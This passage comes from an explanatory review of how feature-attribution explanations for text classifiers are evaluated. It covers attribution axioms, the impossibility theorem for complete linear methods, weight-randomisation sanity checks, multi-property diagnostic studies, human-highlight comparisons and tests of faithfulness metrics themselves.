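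To meet it, the same work builds masking into a model's first stage of training instead of adding it during fine-tuning. Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, learns by reconstructing texts in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked. Masking a token in the prompt therefore produces the kind of input the model saw in training, and the attribution is the resulting change in an output token's logit. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison can't isolate masking's effect on performance, since the models differ in computation and Steerling-8B also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts.

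Validity alone doesn't make an explanation accurate, and few developers can train a language model from scratch to achieve it. For an ordinary film classifier, replacing "eastwood" with another actor's name comes closer to validity than masking does, because the result is still a normal review. But the swap only compares two names, so it would show no change in a classifier that treats every actor's name as praise.

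## Can axioms, stability tests or human judgement decide between explanations?

When an explanation does badly in a deletion test, the cause may be the altered text, the classifier or the explanation itself. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an experiment to distinguish these causes, so they turned to axioms, rules that any attribution should obey whatever the model or data. Other researchers check whether an explanation changes when the model does, or compare it with what people would highlight.

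### Four axioms

With f for the model's output, x for the input and b for the baseline, the main axioms are:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(b).
- Sensitivity (a): if x and b differ in only one token and give different outputs, that token's score is not zero.
- Sensitivity (b): a token that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same scores.

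| Axiom | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Sensitivity (a) | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Sensitivity (b) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Implementation invariance | Holds | Holds | Holds |

The plain gradient fails in both ways on the saturated function 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. Occlusion fails completeness on x₁·x₂, where its scores add up to 2 but the output changes by only 1.

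Occlusion satisfies sensitivity (a) because, when only one token differs from the baseline, replacing that token turns the input into the baseline. But a real review differs from its baseline in nearly every token, so the axiom hardly constrains how its tokens are scored. For example, occlusion still gives both tokens zero in min(1, x₁ + x₂) when x₁ = x₂ = 1.

Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation break implementation invariance, because they replace gradients with differences over large steps, and the chain rule doesn't hold for such differences. For example, the networks max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂) have equal outputs whenever neither input is negative. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated gradients gives 1.5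 and −0.5 for both. SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy implementation invariance, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

Implementation invariance conflicts with one view of faithfulness, that an explanation should show how a model reached its output. The two programs for Camburu and colleagues' film review work differently but give every text the same score, so the axiom requires identical explanations for them. The axiom applies only to networks that give the same output for every possible input, including vectors that aren't the embedding of any word. Hao's nearly identical hand-built networks could therefore get different maps without violating it.

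### What the axioms leave open

Some odd methods satisfy all four axioms. One starts from the baseline, reveals the tokens from left to right, and credits each with the change it causes. For x₁·x₂ it gives scores of 0 and 1, which differ only because of the reading order. A further axiom, symmetry, rules this out by requiring equal scores for interchangeable tokens with equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the straight path of integrated gradients always satisfies symmetry.

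The Shapley value, which averages attributions over several paths, also satisfies symmetry. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while the Shapley value assigns ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either result "somewhat subjective".

Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for integrated gradients and Shapley values, and the preference should depend on how the explanation will be used. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness when the model's score itself matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. A developer who wants to know whether removing "eastwood" would change a label doesn't benefit from attribution scores that add up. Completeness doesn't apply to sufficient input subsets, which are sets of tokens without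 scores.

### What the impossibility theorem says

Completeness can even make it harder to infer from a feature's score how the model would respond if that feature changed a little. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about this inference for methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

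A model with one feature shows the difficulty. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0):

| Model | Score | Output if x rises slightly above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | 1 | Rises |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | Falls |
| max(x, ½) | ½ | Rises |

The first two models have the same score but respond in opposite ways. The first and third are identical near x = 1 but have different scores. A complete score depends on what the model does at the baseline, which may be far from the input.

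The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which the output might respond as one feature varies near its current value, such as rising or falling. A test looks only at the attribution and decides which response the model has. Let p be the probability that the test correctly recognises the first response, and q the same for the second, each calculated for the model on which the test does worst. Then

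p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives p = q = ½, which reaches the same limit, hence the phrase "no better than random guessing". The phrase describes the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't mean that half of all integrated gradients maps are wrong.

The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around its current value and the baseline to put some weight outside the neighbourhood. The class of models must include ones that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions correctly identify the response.

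The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy its requirements. Summaries sometimes misstate it. For example, Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements.

Complete scores still divide up the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, still reliably shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. Users can also query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features and a model whose output never changes faster than its input. About 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, with a success rate over 90% and no false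 alarms.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, because a worst-case theorem can't show how often attribution methods fail on ordinary networks. They tested whether each method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to small changes. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

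None of the experiments used text, where the usual question is how removing or replacing a word changes the output. The theorem doesn't directly cover masking, because masking moves the token all the way to the baseline. But integrated gradients has a similar problem there, since it gives the same attributions for the toy models min(1, x₁ + x₂) and x₁·x₂, which respond very differently to masking one token. For "eastwood", the direct approach is to run the classifier on the same review with a hundred other names in its place.

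### Does the explanation change when the model does?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. A network's weights hold everything it learned in training, so replacing them with random values should change the explanation. The researchers compared the maps before and after randomising all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in a single layer. A second test compares the model's maps with those of a model trained on shuffled labels.

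The best-known failure is guided backpropagation, an image method that keeps only non-negative gradients on the backward pass. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists it among the methods that Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's parameters and training data. Sarpong and Commey report that the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients pass both tests.

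Even this failure depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. On such images, the test gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

Passing the weight randomisation test is also weak evidence for a method. A method that assigned new random scores on every run would pass, because its maps would always change. The test can detect a method that mostly reproduces the input, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

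Zafar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, adapted the test to text. They built classifiers from BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of each, and trained them on four data sets: film reviews, single sentences from film reviews, financial headlines and short biographies. They then compared each classifier with two others. One had the same training but a different random seed, and the two agreed on the vast majority of predictions. The other had untrained layers on top of the language network. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the top 25% of tokens, for texts on which both classifiers chose the same label:

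| Method | New seed | Untrained top layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random selections would have a similarity of about 14%. A similarity of 68% means the two maps share roughly eight of every ten top tokens, and 56% means about seven. So the rankings change with the seed, but much of the top quarter stays the same.

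The second column is more troubling for the gradient methods, because the trained classifier's maps were about as similar to the untrained classifier's maps as to those of its trained twin. But Zafar and colleagues randomised only the layers above the language network, which had already learned a great deal from other text, and the gradients pass through that shared network in every case. Randomising it as well would be a stricter test, which they leave for later work.

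They also count it as a failure that explanations of the untrained classifier beat random ones in a deletion test. This seems mistaken, because even an untrained network's labels depend on some tokens more than others. But the result does show that a good deletion score is not evidence that the classifier learned anything sensible.

### A fault in the explanation, or a real difference?

Implementation invariance requires identical explanations only when two classifiers give equal outputs on every possible input. Zafar and colleagues treat their two trained classifiers as functionally equivalent, but these only usually chose the same label, so the axiom doesn't require their maps to match. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful". One classifier may rely on the first word and the other on the second. Both would label the review positive, but faithful explanations of them should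 differ. Zafar and colleagues themselves suggest this kind of redundancy as a cause of the different maps.

Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion satisfy implementation invariance, so if two classifiers get different maps with the same settings and an accurate calculation, their functions must differ somewhere. They may differ only on inputs that no text can produce, such as half-strength embeddings, or on masked text that neither classifier saw in training. With LIME and KernelSHAP, random sampling can also change the map, so a developer should first rerun the method on one model to see how much the map varies.

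She can then test the disputed word in both classifiers with ordinary sentences. If replacing "superb" with "decent" lowers the logit by 2 in one and by 0.1 in the other, the classifiers really do respond differently to the word. A seed test alone can't show that the explanation is faulty, but it gives a reason not to treat one model's map as a fact about the task.

### Five properties in one study

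In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues tried to allow for real differences between models. They measured how far apart two models' internal activations were on a text, and checked whether their explanations differed more when the activations did. This is better than expecting identical maps, although averaging over layers and neurons gives only a rough picture of how a model processes a text.

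The study calls this property rationale consistency and measures four others:

- Dataset consistency is the same comparison between two texts in one model.
- Human agreement is how highly a method ranks the words that annotators marked.
- Confidence indication is how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness is how quickly the model's performance falls as a mask replaces the highest-scoring words.

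Atanasova and colleagues applied these measures to convolutional networks, LSTMs and BERT, on e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five. These are some of the averages for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
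| Gradient × input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

They conclude that gradient methods perform best, since a gradient method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of model and data set. How each gradient was reduced to a single number mattered at least as much. The L2 version of gradient × input multiplies matching entries of the gradient and embedding and then takes the norm, which removes the sign. The mean version, which ranks tokens exactly as the usual dot product does, was among the worst methods. The study left out integrated gradients.

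The average is also hard to interpret. On film reviews, random scores, which contain no information about the model, beat occlusion by a wide margin. Occlusion, LIME and sampled Shapley values generally predicted the model's confidence best, so a developer who cared about that property would choose differently than by the average. Averaging also lets agreement with people offset poor faithfulness, and Atanasova and colleagues found that high scores on one often came without high scores on the other.

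### What people would have highlighted

The evidence a model relies on can be far from what people would choose. In a set of beer reviews, annotators had marked the sentences that discuss each aspect of the beer, such as its aroma. When Carter and colleagues gave their LSTM only the marked sentences, it often did not make the same decision as it had from the full review, even though a person could have judged the aroma from those sentences.

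The LSTM may have relied on words about taste or appearance, since a reviewer who likes a beer's aroma often likes the rest of it too. It may also have reacted oddly to a review with most of its text masked. Either way, the marked sentences were not a sufficient subset for this model, and an explanation that presented them as one would have been wrong. Atanasova and colleagues add that people who rate explanations often disagree with one another and mostly judge what looks reasonable to them.

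People can also misread an accurate highlight. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed readers heat maps over text and asked how important particular words were to the model. The colours gave the answer directly, but irrelevant features such as a word's length still influenced the readers' judgements. Adjusting the colours to compensate, or replacing the heat map with a bar chart, reduced some of these distortions. Such studies can reveal problems with how scores are displayed, but not whether the scores are right, since readers could misread a faithful map and an unfaithful one in the same way.

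### Testing the tests

Researchers have also begun to test the criteria themselves, because they can contradict each other. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example using the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". The sufficiency score ranked deleting one word at a time as the best of four methods and LIME as the worst. A score based on how many words must be removed before the label flips gave the opposite order.

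They therefore measured each metric's diagnosticity, which is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, they paired explanations from real methods with random scores and assumed that the real ones were better. The table gives averages over three data sets:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- |
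| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency score | 74% | 75% |
| Share of words removed before the label flips | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word flips the label | 8% | 10% |

The last metric's 8% is low because removing one word rarely flips a label, so most pairs tie, and a tie counts as a failure. It doesn't mean that the metric rates random scores higher.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and the sufficiency score, which performed best in the test and need few runs of the model. But telling a real method from random scores should be easy, and these two metrics still failed about a quarter of the time. Some of those failures may be due to the explanations being tested, because the "real" ones included signed averages of gradients, which can be little better than random. The test also can't show whether a metric would correctly choose between LIME and integrated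 gradients, which is what a developer needs to know.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) tried a softer form of deletion, which blanks out part of each token's embedding according to its score. Diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for a normalised version of comprehensiveness, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chan and colleagues reported far higher figures for the ordinary metrics, so diagnosticity seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Which attribution methods came out best still depended on the metric.

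In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found a way to avoid random explanations. They studied explanations that language models write in words. They gave two copies of a model different false facts in their prompts, so that one treated Rihanna as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. A good metric should score each copy's own reason higher than the other copy's.

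One study tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. No metric beat the chance level of 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the model's written reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly above chance in only five. Another metric, which replaces the reasoning with dots, scored 0.824 for Qwen and 0.280 for Gemma on fact-checking.

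Some of the failures have simpler causes. Two metrics scored close to zero because they produce only yes-or-no scores, which usually tie. When Zaman and Srivastava gave the dots metric the same yes-or-no form, its score fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Editing the model also didn't always make it adopt the false facts. On a task about capital cities, the edited model gave the supposedly faithful explanation the higher probability less than half the time, so results on that task are weak evidence about the metrics.

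These metrics judge written explanations, so their scores don't carry over to token highlights, but the design of the test could. A researcher could train two classifiers on different planted tokens, give both a text containing both tokens, and check whether comprehensiveness is higher for each classifier's own token than for the other. The plain gradient succeeded with Zhou and Shah's planted sentences despite its low comprehensiveness, which gives some reason to doubt that the metric would pass.
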